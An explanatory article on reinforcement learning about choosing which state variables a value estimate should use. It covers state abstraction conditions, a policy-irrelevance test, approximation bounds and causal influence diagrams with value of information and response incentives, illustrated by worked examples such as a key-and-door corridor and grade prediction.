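# Selecting which input features an agent's value estimates should depend on

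## What are value estimates, and why must their inputs be chosen?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward over time. Nearly all reinforcement learning methods use a value estimate, which is a learned prediction of the total future reward from a given situation, or from a given action in that situation. For example, a delivery robot might learn to estimate a high value when its battery is full and the next address is close.

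The robot's sensors also record the colour of the carpet, the time of day and the temperature in the corridor. Either a person must choose which readings the estimate uses, or the learning process must learn this from experience. An estimate that ignores the battery level will sometimes be badly wrong. It may also be wrong if it depends on carpet colour and the carpet happened to be blue wherever training went well. Which readings matter is a question about causes, but the robot collects correlations, many of them produced by its own behaviour.

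### Rewards, returns and values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which has five parts: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P$, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At step $t$ the agent is in state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. It receives the reward $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$ and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s_t, a_t)$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that earlier history does not help to predict the next state and reward once the current state and action are known. A state usually consists of several measurements, and each measurement that a model could take as input is called a state variable, or feature.

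A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the agent's rule of behaviour: the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The return is what the agent tries to make large:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

The return is the sum of all future rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ for every step the agent takes to reach it. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the shorter route has the higher return. In a task that is sure to end, $\gamma$ can be 1, so that every reward counts in full.

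Returns vary with luck, so the useful quantities are averages. The state value $V$ and the action value $Q$ are

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a]$$

$V$ is the average return of an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. $Q$ is its average return if it first takes action $a$, whatever $\pi$ would have recommended, and only then goes back to following $\pi$. The two fit together:

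$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s'), \qquad V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, and the value of a state is the average value of the actions the policy might take there. The superscript $\pi$ indicates that these values depend on the policy. If the agent's future behavior changes, the value of its current state can change too, even if the rewards stay the same.

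People often call three different functions "the reward". The reward function $R$ is part of the problem definition. It takes the state and the action (sometimes also the next state) and returns the immediate reward. A reward model is a learned substitute for $R$, used when nobody can write $R$ down. Murphy writes such a model as $f(o, a; w)$, where $o$ is an observation, $a$ is an action and $w$ are adjustable parameters. Engineers often fit reward models to human judgments. For example, people pick the better of two chatbot replies, and the model, which takes the text of the prompt and a reply as input, learns to score the preferred reply higher. A value estimate takes a state, or a state and an action, and predicts the cumulative reward from that point on, so a variable can be irrelevant to the reward at this step and still be decisive for the value.

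### The Key2Door corridor

A corridor task in *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) shows how much one input can matter. The agent must collect a key at the beginning of the corridor and then open a door at the far end. It observes its location $L$, a number from 0 to 6, and a bit $X$, which is 1 if it holds the key and 0 if it does not. It can move left or right. It receives +1 for reaching the door with the key and 0 for reaching it without the key, and it loses 0.01 for every step. In training, the agent always starts in cell 2, so it has to go back for the key before heading to the door.

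Suppose an agent is in cell 6, right beside the door, and the episode ends when it reaches the door. With the key, moving right is worth 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. Without it, the same move is worth 0 − 0.01 = −0.01. (Suau's table gives 1 and 0 for these two cases, apparently with no penalty for the last step.) If the agent has the key, moving left first adds two steps, so that move is worth 1 − 0.03 = 0.97. If the agent doesn't have the key and the key is in cell 0, fetching the key takes six steps and reaching the door takes seven more, so moving left is worth 1 − 0.13 = 0.87. All four values are undiscounted and assume that the agent acts optimally after its first move.

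| In cell 6 | Move right | Move left |
|---|---|---|
| With the key | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Without the key | −0.01 | 0.87 |

The best action depends on the key. Now remove $X$ from the inputs. The estimate can then hold only one number for moving right from cell 6, and that number has to serve for both rows. Suau defines it as an average over the states that the remaining variables can no longer tell apart, each weighted by how often the agent visits it:

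$$Q^\pi(l, a) = \sum_x P^\pi(x \mid l)\, Q^\pi(l, x, a)$$

If the agent holds the key on a share $p$ of its visits to cell 6, the merged value of moving right is $p - 0.01$, and that of moving left is $0.87 + 0.10p$. At $p = 0.5$ these are 0.49 and 0.92. The value 0.49 is wrong in every situation the agent can be in. An agent that picks the higher value therefore always turns left at cell 6, with or without the key, and never opens the door. If $p$ is above about 0.98, moving right has the higher value, and the agent moves right even without the key. More training does not help, because it would only estimate the same average more precisely.

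### Too few inputs and too many

Murphy's overview calls this kind of merger perceptual aliasing. For example, a robot in a building sees a door, but the same image could come from many places, each of which may call for a different action. A missing variable harms value estimates only where the merged situations differ in value.

Including every available input also causes problems. Suppose a lamp in the corridor flickers at random. The lamp is a distractor, an input that affects neither the reward nor any variable the reward depends on. A learner that keeps a separate entry for every combination of inputs needs 14 entries for location and key, 28 with the lamp, and 14,336 with ten such lamps. It has to learn the same few facts again for each pattern of lamps on and off. A neural network has no such table and can apply what it learns from one pattern to another, but it still has to learn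 from data that the lamps are irrelevant. With few episodes and many lamps, one lamp will by chance have been on more often in the successful episodes.

Some surplus inputs can mislead even when data are plentiful. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a self-driving car that trains in sunny California and comes to associate a blue sky with safety. The sky is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts reward in the training data without causing it, so the link can break. Chance correlations with a lamp fade as data accumulate, but the correlation with the sky persists as long as all the data come from California.

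The inputs can also be selected during training rather than by hand. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) observe in *Bad Habits* that neural networks modelling policies and values learn to disregard variables that seem unnecessary for the estimate. This selection is harder to inspect, and it can go wrong in the same two ways.

Selecting variables also differs from constructing them. Selection keeps some of the available measurements and drops the rest, while construction computes new variables from them, as when an encoder compresses a camera image into a short list of numbers. In the corridor one could construct "steps still needed to finish", which is $7 - L$ with the key and $7 + L$ without it. This number ranges from 1 to 13 and determines the value of the best play, which is 1 minus 0.01 for each step. Selection would need two variables to do as well, because neither the location nor the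 key is enough alone. But computing the constructed number still requires both measurements, so construction does not remove the need to choose inputs. Construction is sometimes unavoidable. In the earlier version of the corridor that Suau and his co-authors used in 2023, no current input shows whether the agent has the key, so the agent has to infer it from its record of past locations.

### Causes and correlations

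We need causal terms to explain why the lamp and the sky are bad inputs. A causal diagram is a graph whose arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects. For example, if oversleeping makes a commuter miss the bus, and missing the bus makes her late, the diagram is oversleeping → missed bus → late arrival. The lack of an arrow directly from oversleeping to late arrival means that oversleeping causes lateness only by making her miss the bus.

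A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate though neither affects the other. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children tend to have bigger feet and read better.

Confounding can also distort the estimate of a real effect. Evening coffee disturbs sleep, but long working hours also disturb sleep directly and lead people to drink more coffee. The route coffee ← long hours → poor sleep is a back-door path, which is a path between a supposed cause and its supposed effect that starts with an arrow pointing into the cause. This path adds a correlation between coffee and poor sleep that coffee does not cause.

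The do-operator distinguishes setting a variable from observing it. $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of $y$ among cases where someone observes the value $x$, while $P(y \mid do(x))$ is the probability of $y$ under an intervention that sets the variable to $x$ from outside. For example, a low barometer reading indicates that a storm is likely, but pushing the needle down doesn't affect the weather.

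Where the confounder is on record, one can recover the second quantity from the first. For an action $a$ in state $s$ and a variable $z$ that closes the back-door paths, the back-door adjustment, as da Costa Cunha and colleagues give it, is

$$P(r \mid s, do(a)) = \sum_z P(r \mid s, a, z)\, P(z \mid s)$$

In plain observation, each $z$ is weighted by $P(z \mid s, a)$, its frequency among the cases in state $s$ where somebody chose $a$. The adjustment uses its frequency among all cases in that state. Some invented numbers for the coffee example show how much this can change the estimate. Suppose half of a town works long hours, and 80% of those people drink evening coffee, compared with 20% of the rest. Among the overworked, 60% sleep badly with coffee and 50% without it. Among the others, the figures are 30% and 20%. Coffee adds ten percentage points in either group, but 54% of all drinkers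 sleep badly compared with 26% of all abstainers, a gap of 28 points. Weighting each group by one half gives 45% and 35%, a gap of ten points.

An agent uses its action values $Q$ to choose what to do, so it needs to estimate the reward that follows from $do(a)$, which may differ from the reward that tended to accompany $a$ in the records. The two are the same when nothing except the observed state influenced both the choice of action and its results. This condition holds for the action when the agent picks its own actions from its own inputs. It often fails in records of a human expert, who may have noticed things that no sensor picked up.

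Controlling for more variables is not always safer, because some of them may be colliders. A collider is a common effect of two variables, and conditioning on it can create a correlation between them where there was none. For example, a dead battery and an empty tank are normally unrelated, but either will stop a car from starting. Once the driver knows that the car won't start, a full tank makes a dead battery more likely. Giving a model an input amounts to conditioning on it, so an extra input can also be misleading in this way.

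D-separation combines these cases into one rule for finding which independences a diagram implies. Let $Z$ be a set of variables whose values are known. A path between two variables is blocked if it contains a non-collider that is in $Z$, or a collider such that neither it nor any of its downstream effects is in $Z$. If every path between the two variables is blocked, $Z$ d-separates them, and the diagram implies that they are independent given $Z$. For example, burning toast makes smoke, and smoke sets off the alarm, so if you already know how much smoke is in the kitchen, learning about the toast doesn't help you predict the alarm. The battery and the tank are d-separated when $Z$ is empty, but not when $Z$ contains the failed start.

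### Where the data come from

The averages in a value estimate depend on which situations appear in the data, and those depend on the behaviour policy, the rule used to choose actions when the data were collected. In on-policy learning, the behaviour policy is the one the agent is currently improving, so each update uses fresh experience and then discards it. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used method, works this way. Off-policy learning can also use data from other policies, such as earlier versions of the agent, a random explorer or a human operator. DQN (the deep Q-network), which Suau and colleagues compare with PPO, stores past experiences in a replay buffer and trains on samples from it, so its data come from a mixture of old policies.

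In off-policy learning, a return that followed from one policy's later choices is weak evidence of the return another policy would get. One remedy is to weight each recorded return by how much more or less likely its sequence of actions would have been under the policy of interest. This works only if the behaviour policy at least occasionally took every action that the policy of interest would take. If a log of corridor runs contains no case of an agent turning left in cell 6 without the key, no reweighting will produce the 0.87, and any estimate for that move is an extrapolation from other cells.

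## When can a variable be left out without changing the agent's values?

State abstraction means treating several states as one. Dropping a variable is a simple case that merges all states differing only in that variable. An abstraction is a function $\phi$ that maps each original state $s$ to a merged state $\phi(s)$. In the corridor task, for example, dropping the lamp maps (location, key, lamp) to (location, key). The agent can safely drop the lamp but not the key. Whether a merger is safe depends on whether the agent has to get the next reward, the value, or only the choice of action right.

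### A three-variable example

Suppose a state consists of three numbers, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. The reward at each step equals the current $x_1$. The next $x_1$ equals the current $x_2$, while $x_2$ stays fixed and $x_3$ is random noise. No action affects any of them, and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent therefore receives $x_1$ now and $x_2$ at every later step:

$$V = x_1 + 0.9\,x_2 + 0.9^2 x_2 + \dots = x_1 + \frac{0.9}{1 - 0.9}\,x_2 = x_1 + 9x_2$$

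A reward model needs only $x_1$, but the value estimate also needs $x_2$, which has nine times the weight. With $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 5$, the value is 47, and 45 of that comes from $x_2$, which has no effect on the current reward. A designer who kept only the variables that predict the immediate reward would leave out most of the value. Choosing an action requires no variables, because every action leads to the same rewards.

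The pair $x_1, x_2$ is a sufficient state, meaning a set of variables that predicts the reward and its own next values as accurately as the full set does. It is also a minimal state, meaning neither variable can be removed, because the agent needs $x_1$ to predict the current reward and $x_2$ to predict the next value of $x_1$.

The need for $x_2$ can be hard to detect from data, because a learner trained on long episodes would have very little error without it. From the second step of each episode onwards, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal, so the formula $10x_1$ gives the right value. It is wrong only at the first step, where $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 5$ and it gives 20 instead of 47.

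### Five conditions for merging states

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) classifies exact abstractions into five kinds by what two states must have in common to be merged. The kinds range from the finest, which permits the fewest mergers, to the coarsest. Below, $Q^*$ is the value of taking an action in a state and acting optimally afterwards.

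**Same one-step model.** For every action $a$, the two states must give the same reward and the same chance of moving into each merged state $g$:

$$R(s_1,a) = R(s_2,a), \qquad \sum_{s' \in g} P(s' \mid s_1,a) = \sum_{s' \in g} P(s' \mid s_2,a)$$

Because the second equation concerns merged states, two states can count as alike even if they lead to different lamp settings. When an abstraction only drops variables, this condition holds exactly when the remaining variables form a sufficient state. Distractors can always be dropped, and *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) defines this kind of noise formally. It has no effect on the reward, and the transition probabilities split into one factor for the relevant part of the state and another for the noise, with neither part influencing the other.

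The agent can merge two states if they have the **same action values under every policy**, meaning $Q^\pi(s_1,a) = Q^\pi(s_2,a)$ for every action $a$ and every policy $\pi$. In the three-variable example, this lets it merge the state $x_1 = 9, x_2 = 0$ with the state $x_1 = 0, x_2 = 1$. The first gives a reward of 9 now and nothing later, while the second gives nothing now and 1 at every later step, which is also worth 9. The one-step condition keeps these states separate because their immediate rewards differ.

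For this condition to be coarser than the first, "every policy" must mean every policy that treats merged states alike. Suppose the corridor's lamp stays on or off for a whole episode, and a policy walks right when it is on and left when it is off. The lamp is a distractor, but it affects that policy's action values. Luo and colleagues attach a similar condition to a policy-based measure of how alike two states are. They prove that the measure filters out noise when the policy ignores the noise.

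The **same optimal action values** condition requires only that $Q^*(s_1,a) = Q^*(s_2,a)$ for every action $a$. For example, an unguarded staircase at the far end of a building lowers the value of a policy that wanders at random, but it doesn't change $Q^*$ in a room from which a robot acting optimally would never go near it.

A coarser condition requires only that the states merged by leaving out a variable share the same best action, with the same value. The values of inferior actions may differ. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, give a grid world with four variables: the position coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter. One action raises the colour, with a penalty that grows with the current colour. An abstraction that preserves all optimal action values must therefore keep X, Y and the colour. But the colour affects neither the best action nor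 its value, so X and Y are enough under the coarser condition.

States that differ only in the omitted variable must have the **same best action**, but their values may differ. In the same grid world, X alone is enough because Y affects how much the best action is worth but not which action is best.

Leaving out variables can greatly reduce the number of states. If the colour and the counter can each take $d$ values, the number of states in the full grid world is proportional to $d^2$. Keeping the optimal action values reduces this to a number proportional to $d$, and under the two coarsest conditions the number doesn't depend on $d$.

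### What each condition guarantees

An agent can use a merged state $\phi(s)$ in planning, where it computes the best policy from a model of the task, or in learning. Q-learning, a common method that needs no model, moves the estimate of $Q(\phi(s),a)$ after each step towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(\phi(s'),a')$, the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. Walsh and colleagues summarise the guarantees for both planning and learning.

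| Merged states share | Planning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| One-step model | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Action values of every policy | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Optimal action values | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Best action and its value | Optimal | May not converge unless the behaviour policy is fixed, but the highest-valued action is optimal either way |
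| Best action only | Can be suboptimal | Can converge to a suboptimal policy |

*Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (2019) restates the usual conditions for convergence to optimal action values. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and its adjustments must shrink at a suitable rate.

The pattern in the table comes from averaging. As in the key corridor, each action value of a merged state is an average over the original states, with some weight $\omega(s)$ on each. In planning the designer picks the weights. In Q-learning they depend on how often the agent visits each state. Provided that merged states have the same optimal state value, the result is

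$$\bar{Q}(g,a) = \sum_{s \in g} \omega(s)\, Q^*(s,a)$$

If the merged states agree on every $Q^*(s,a)$, the weights make no difference. If they agree only on the best action and its value, the weights affect only the inferior actions. The average values of those actions may keep drifting as the agent's behaviour changes, so Q-learning may not converge. But the agent still chooses correctly, because an average of numbers no higher than the best value cannot exceed it.

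If leaving out a variable merges states that share only their best action, the agent's values can change. The states have different optimal values, so the merged state's value is a mixture of them, and Q-learning uses that mixture to evaluate the actions that led there.

### How learning fails when only the best action matches

Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, call a variable policy-irrelevant in a state if the same action is optimal there whatever value the variable takes. They show with a four-state task that dropping such a variable can make learning fail.

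Two bits, $X$ and $Y$, describe the state, and the agent has two actions, A and B. When $X = 0$, A gives a reward of 0 and leads to a rich state, while B gives a reward of 1 and leads to a poor state. Both of these states have $X = 1$. In the rich state, either action gives a reward of 3. In the poor state, A gives 0 and B gives 1. The episode ends after this second action, and there is no discounting. The total reward is therefore 3 if the agent starts with A and at most 2 if it starts with B.

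$Y$ distinguishes the rich state from the poor one. The policy "A when $X = 0$, B when $X = 1$" is optimal and does not depend on $Y$, so $Y$ is policy-irrelevant everywhere.

If the rich and poor states are merged, and a share $p$ of the agent's visits to $X = 1$ are to the rich state, then at $X = 1$ action B has the value $3p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 2p$ and A has $3p$. So at $X = 0$ the agent estimates $1 + 2p$ for A and $2 + 2p$ for B. It prefers B by one point for every value of $p$, even though A is actually better by one point. The estimates also depend on how often the agent chooses each action. At $p = 0.5$ the merged state is worth 2. Once the agent prefers B and tries A only one time in ten, $p$ falls to 0.1 and the merged state is worth 1.2, although neither the rich state nor the poor one has changed.

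The problem is that the agent needs $Y$ to judge the action before $X = 1$, though not to choose an action at $X = 1$. Comparing whole policies by their total reward avoids this. The four policies that use only $X$ earn 3, 3, 2 and 1, so a direct comparison finds an optimal one. Walsh and colleagues note that policy search may still work under this coarsest condition, even though Q-learning can fail.

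### Jong and Stone's test and their remedy

An agent that knows the model can check policy irrelevance by solving the task and listing all the optimal actions in each state. This check is harder with learned values. Both actions are equally good in the rich state, but a single run of Q-learning will usually give one of them a slightly higher estimate. If that action is A, the agent appears to need $Y$ to choose correctly.

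Jong and Stone therefore ran Q-learning 25 times and applied a statistical test to the estimates. For each state $s'$ and each pair of actions, the test gives a significance level $p_{s',a,a'}$ for the hypothesis that $a$ is at least as good as $a'$. They combine these levels as

$$p = \max_a \min_{s'} \min_{a' \neq a} p_{s',a,a'}$$

where $s'$ ranges over the states that differ only in the variable under test. In words, they look for one action that holds up against every rival at every value of the variable. If $p$ is below 0.05, they reject the hypothesis that the variable is irrelevant. In the four-state task, the test gave 0.731 and 0.367 for $Y$, which they accepted as irrelevant, and 0.001 and 0.000 for $X$, which they kept.

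The test treats a variable as irrelevant by default, so with too few runs it would drop variables that matter. Jong and Stone's second method samples possible models of the task and solves each one. It needs less experience but more computation.

Variables that each pass the test alone may not be safe to drop together. If the same sensor reading appears twice among the inputs, either copy can be dropped while the other remains, but dropping both may change the agent's values. Jong and Stone test single variables first and then larger sets.

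Their remedy for the learning failure uses options. An option is a small policy that the agent can start like a single action but that may run for many steps. The option ignores the irrelevant variables, while the main learner uses the full state to decide whether to start it. When the option ends, it receives credit according to the main learner's value for the full state reached, so the rich and poor states keep their separate values. If ignoring a variable does harm somewhere, the main learner can learn not to use the option there.

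Jong and Stone tried this on Taxi, a standard task with 500 states in which a taxi on a five-by-five grid picks up a passenger and drives to one of four destinations. The test correctly identified the destination as policy-irrelevant while the passenger is still waiting. They then moved the learned abstractions to ten-by-ten grids with new obstacles. Agents with the options learned an optimal policy much faster than ordinary Q-learning, on average over 25 trials, even though they had more values to estimate. However, finding the abstractions took 25 runs of about 75,000 steps each, or nearly 1.9 million steps in the original task. The method makes most sense when several similar tasks can use the same abstractions.

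### Value-relevant and decision-relevant variables

While the taxi's passenger waits to be picked up, a more distant destination lowers the value because the drive will be longer, but the taxi should take the same route to the passenger either way. The destination is therefore value-relevant, because it changes the action values, but not yet decision-relevant, because it doesn't change which action has the highest value.

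Suppose we change the three-variable example so that, at the first step only, the agent may accept a payment worth 20 today in place of every reward after the current one. Refusing is worth $x_1 + 9x_2$ and accepting is worth $x_1 + 20$. The $x_1$ cancels, so the agent should accept if $x_2$ is below 20/9, or about 2.2. The reward from the current state depends on $x_1$, the decision depends on $x_2$, and the value depends on both. If the payment replaced the current reward as well, the agent would have to compare $x_1 + 9x_2$ with 20, and the decision would depend on both variables.

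Whether a variable can be left out depends on how the estimate will be used. If the estimate only has to rank the actions in the current state, variables that affect the value but not the choice of action can be left out. If it is also used to train the estimates for earlier states, as in Q-learning, leaving them out can cause the failure seen in the four-state task. They should also be kept if a person will read the estimate, for example to decide whether a taxi trip is worth making.

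Evaluating one existing policy is less demanding than finding the best one. *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States* (2024) requires merged states to have equal action values only under the policy being evaluated. This allows more states to be merged than requiring equal values under every policy would, but the paper notes that it is unclear how to directly derive abstractions that meet this condition, so it considers conditions on the model instead.

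### When merged states are only nearly alike

Exact equality is rare in practice. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, generated random tasks with 100 states and found no two states with identical optimal action values, so an exact abstraction based on those values could merge nothing. They relax the condition: an abstraction may merge two states if their $Q^*$ values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent that plans with the merged states and follows the resulting policy $\pi_\phi$ in the real task loses at most

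$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi_\phi}(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The proof has three steps. First, planning with averages over nearly equal states gives each action value an error of at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Second, the agent may overrate a bad action and underrate the best one, each by that amount, so its choice can be worse than the best by up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Third, the agent may make such a mistake at every time step, so the discounted losses can add up to at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

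No policy can lose more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest possible value, so the bound is uninformative once it reaches that number. The bound reaches it at $\varepsilon = (1-\gamma)/2$.

| Discount factor | Highest possible value | Most the agent can lose at ε = 0.001 | Bound is empty from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.2 | ε = 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.8 | ε = 0.025 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 20 | ε = 0.005 |

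An agent that looks far ahead has to be much stricter about which states it merges. A difference of 0.001 in the action values between merged states could reduce the value the agent achieves by at most 2% of the highest possible value at a discount factor of 0.9, but by as much as 20% at 0.99.

Abel and colleagues also bound the loss when the rewards and transition probabilities, rather than the action values, are within $\varepsilon$ of each other. This bound is far weaker, at $2\varepsilon\,(1 + \gamma(|S|-1))/(1-\gamma)^3$, where $|S|$ is the number of original states. With 100 states and a discount factor of 0.95, it exceeds the largest possible loss once $\varepsilon$ passes about 0.000013. Exact equality of the one-step model is the safest of the five conditions, but near-equality guarantees little because small errors in the transitions can add up across many states and steps.

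These are worst cases, and the actual losses can be much smaller. In the original three-variable example, where no action has any effect, dropping $x_2$ makes the value estimate wrong but doesn't reduce the agent's reward. In experiments with a discount factor of 0.95, Abel and colleagues found that their Taxi agent could merge some states at an $\varepsilon$ between 0.02 and 0.025 without losing any value, although the bound at 0.02 allows a loss of 16 out of 20. With larger $\varepsilon$, the value dropped sharply. They attribute this to the task's single goal, since the agent can't earn the reward at all once a merger hides information it needs to deliver its passenger. In the random tasks, which have many nearly optimal policies, the value declined smoothly. Abel and colleagues had to solve each task before they could decide which states to merge, so the experiments show how much an agent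 could safely merge but don't provide an efficient way to find the mergers.

A lossy abstraction can be the better choice when data are scarce. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes the trade-off in which a coarser abstraction is less faithful to the task but leaves fewer quantities to estimate, so each estimate draws on more data. A variable with a small effect on the values can therefore be worth leaving out until there are enough data to estimate that effect.

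## Can a causal diagram show which variables a decision needs?

The methods described so far for finding removable variables need either a solution to the task or a lot of experience with the task. Designers usually have neither when a task is new, but they often know roughly what affects what. A gardener who has never measured how fast soil dries still knows that rain makes it wetter and that the colour of the watering can doesn't. A causal diagram records this kind of knowledge, and sometimes the diagram alone is enough to prove that a decision can ignore a variable.

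### Diagrams that include decisions

A causal influence diagram is a causal diagram with three kinds of node. Decision nodes are choices the agent makes, utility nodes are quantities whose expected sum it tries to maximise, and chance nodes are all the other variables. An arrow from a variable to a decision node, called an information link, means the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. Choosing a decision's inputs therefore means choosing its information links.

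*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends a calorie intake to keep its user fit. The right intake depends on the user's physical activity, which the program can't observe. It receives a step count, which activity affects, and an estimate of walking distance based only on the step count. Both inputs correlate with activity, but the distance estimate adds no information beyond the step count.

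The value of information of a variable $X$ for a decision $D$ measures how much an input adds:

$$\text{VoI}(X) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi^{X \to D}[U] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi^{X \not\to D}[U]$$

The first term is the best expected total utility with the link from $X$ to $D$, and the second is the best without it. The difference can't be negative, because the best policy can ignore a useless input. A learner with limited data may not find that policy, which is why the flickering lamps in the corridor could make its decisions worse.

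### The test for a requisite observation

An observation is requisite if it could tell the agent something new about a utility that the decision can affect. In terms of d-separation, $X$ is requisite if

$$X \not\perp U^D \mid (Pa^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}$$

$U^D$ is the set of utility nodes downstream of the decision, and $Pa^D$ is the set of the decision's observations. The condition is that at least one path from $X$ to a node in $U^D$ stays open given the decision and all the other observations. If every path is blocked, the best policy without $X$ does as well as the best policy with it.

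Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) prove in *Agent Incentives* that this test can't be improved for diagrams with one decision. A diagram allows $X$ to have positive value of information exactly when $X$ is requisite after adding the link $X \to D$ if it is missing. $X$ must not be downstream of $D$, since an agent can't observe the consequences of a choice before making it. "Allows" means that at least one set of probabilities compatible with the diagram makes $X$ useful, and the proof constructs such a set. In the simplest case, $X$ is a fair coin and the utility is 1 if the decision matches it and 0 otherwise. An agent that sees the coin always gets 1, while one that doesn't gets 0.5 on average, so the coin's value of information is 0.5.

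A variable can also be requisite without affecting the utility or correlating with it. Suppose a program chooses a drug dose by body weight, using a bathroom scale that reads low on carpet. The type of floor doesn't affect the person's weight, but both affect the scale reading, which makes the reading a collider. Observing the reading opens the path floor → reading ← weight → utility, so knowing the floor type lets the program correct the reading. A designer who selected only variables that affect the utility would leave out the floor type.

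### Applying the test to grade prediction

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a university that predicts applicants' grades. The model's inputs are the applicant's gender and high school, and its utility is the accuracy of the prediction. They assume the following diagram:

- race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
- high school → prediction and gender → prediction (the two information links)
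- prediction → accuracy

Gender is not requisite, because conditioning on the prediction and the high school blocks both paths from gender to accuracy. On gender → prediction → accuracy, the prediction is a non-collider, so conditioning on it blocks the path. On gender → prediction ← high school → education → grade → accuracy, the prediction is a collider, so conditioning on it opens the path at that point. But the high school is a non-collider, so conditioning on it blocks the path.

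To test whether the high school is requisite, we condition on the prediction and gender. The path high school → education → grade → accuracy contains neither, so it stays open and the high school is requisite.

Race is not an input, so we first add a link from race to the prediction. The high school or the prediction then blocks every path from race to accuracy. Race could only help to predict grades by indicating which school someone attended, and the model already has the school as an input. Race therefore fails the test, but education and the grade itself pass. *PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), a software library that automates these checks, produces the same list: high school, education and grade.

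A variable can pass the test and still be worth little. Suppose half the applicants come from each of two schools, and the model only predicts whether a grade will be high or low. At school A 70% of students get high grades, and at school B 40% do. Without knowing the school, the model should always predict "high", which is right 55% of the time. If it knows the school, it should predict "low" for B, which raises its accuracy to 65%, so the school's value of information is 0.10. If the figure for school B were 55% instead, the model should predict "high" for everyone, and knowing the school would be worth nothing, even though it correlates with grades. Both sets of numbers fit the same diagram. PyCID has a separate function for computing the value of information, but someone has to supply the probabilities.

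The test also identifies only the variables a decision needs, and a value estimate can need more. In the earlier example, an agent could accept a payment of 20 in place of its later rewards, and the current reward $x_1$ cancelled out of the choice. If the current and later rewards are separate utility nodes, $x_1$ fails the test because the decision can't affect the current reward, but the value estimate still needs $x_1$. A coarser diagram rules out fewer variables. If the designer draws one node for the total reward, $x_1$ passes because the diagram no longer shows that the two parts are added together.

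### Reacting to a variable the agent does not observe

Race has no value of information for the grade predictor, but it can still affect the prediction. In the diagram, race influences which school someone attends, and the prediction depends on the school. Everitt and colleagues call this a response incentive. A variable $X$ has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that setting $X$ from outside would change the decision in some circumstances.

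A diagram allows a response incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path from $X$ to the decision remains after the links from all non-requisite observations are deleted. In the original model, this deletion removes gender → prediction but leaves race → high school → prediction. The table gives the results for this model and for a redesigned one that does not use high school as an input.

| Variable | Value of information, school observed | Response incentive, school observed | Value of information, school hidden | Response incentive, school hidden |
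|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | No | Possible | Possible | No |
| High school | Possible | Possible | Possible | No |
| Education | Possible | No | Possible | No |
| Grade | Possible | No | Possible | No |
| Gender | No | No | No | No |

A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the applicant's race or gender been different. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are unfair in this sense exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. Hiding the applicant's school removes the incentive, though it may make predictions less accurate. Race then has potential value of information, so a new input that correlates with race could make predictions unfair again.

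A response incentive requires both a way to react to the variable and a reason to do so. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, describe a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online and wants students to do well in a test. The number of graduate students affects attendance, and the lecturer can take it into account, so it has a response incentive. Illness among the students also affects attendance, but it has no response incentive because the lecturer can't know about it in advance. The lecturer does know the reviews of a recent paper, but these have no response incentive either because they have nothing to do with the test. Designers sometimes want a response incentive, and Everitt and colleagues mention the example of a shutdown button, which an AI system ought to respond to.

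### When there are several decisions

Suppose a day worker looks at the water level in a tank and puts up a red or green flag. A night worker then sets a valve, and the right setting depends on the level. If the night worker sees both the flag and the level, she learns nothing new from the flag, so the link from the flag to the valve is not requisite. Once we delete that link, the flag no longer affects any utility. The day worker then has no reason to look at the level either, although the link from the level to the flag counted as requisite before the deletion.

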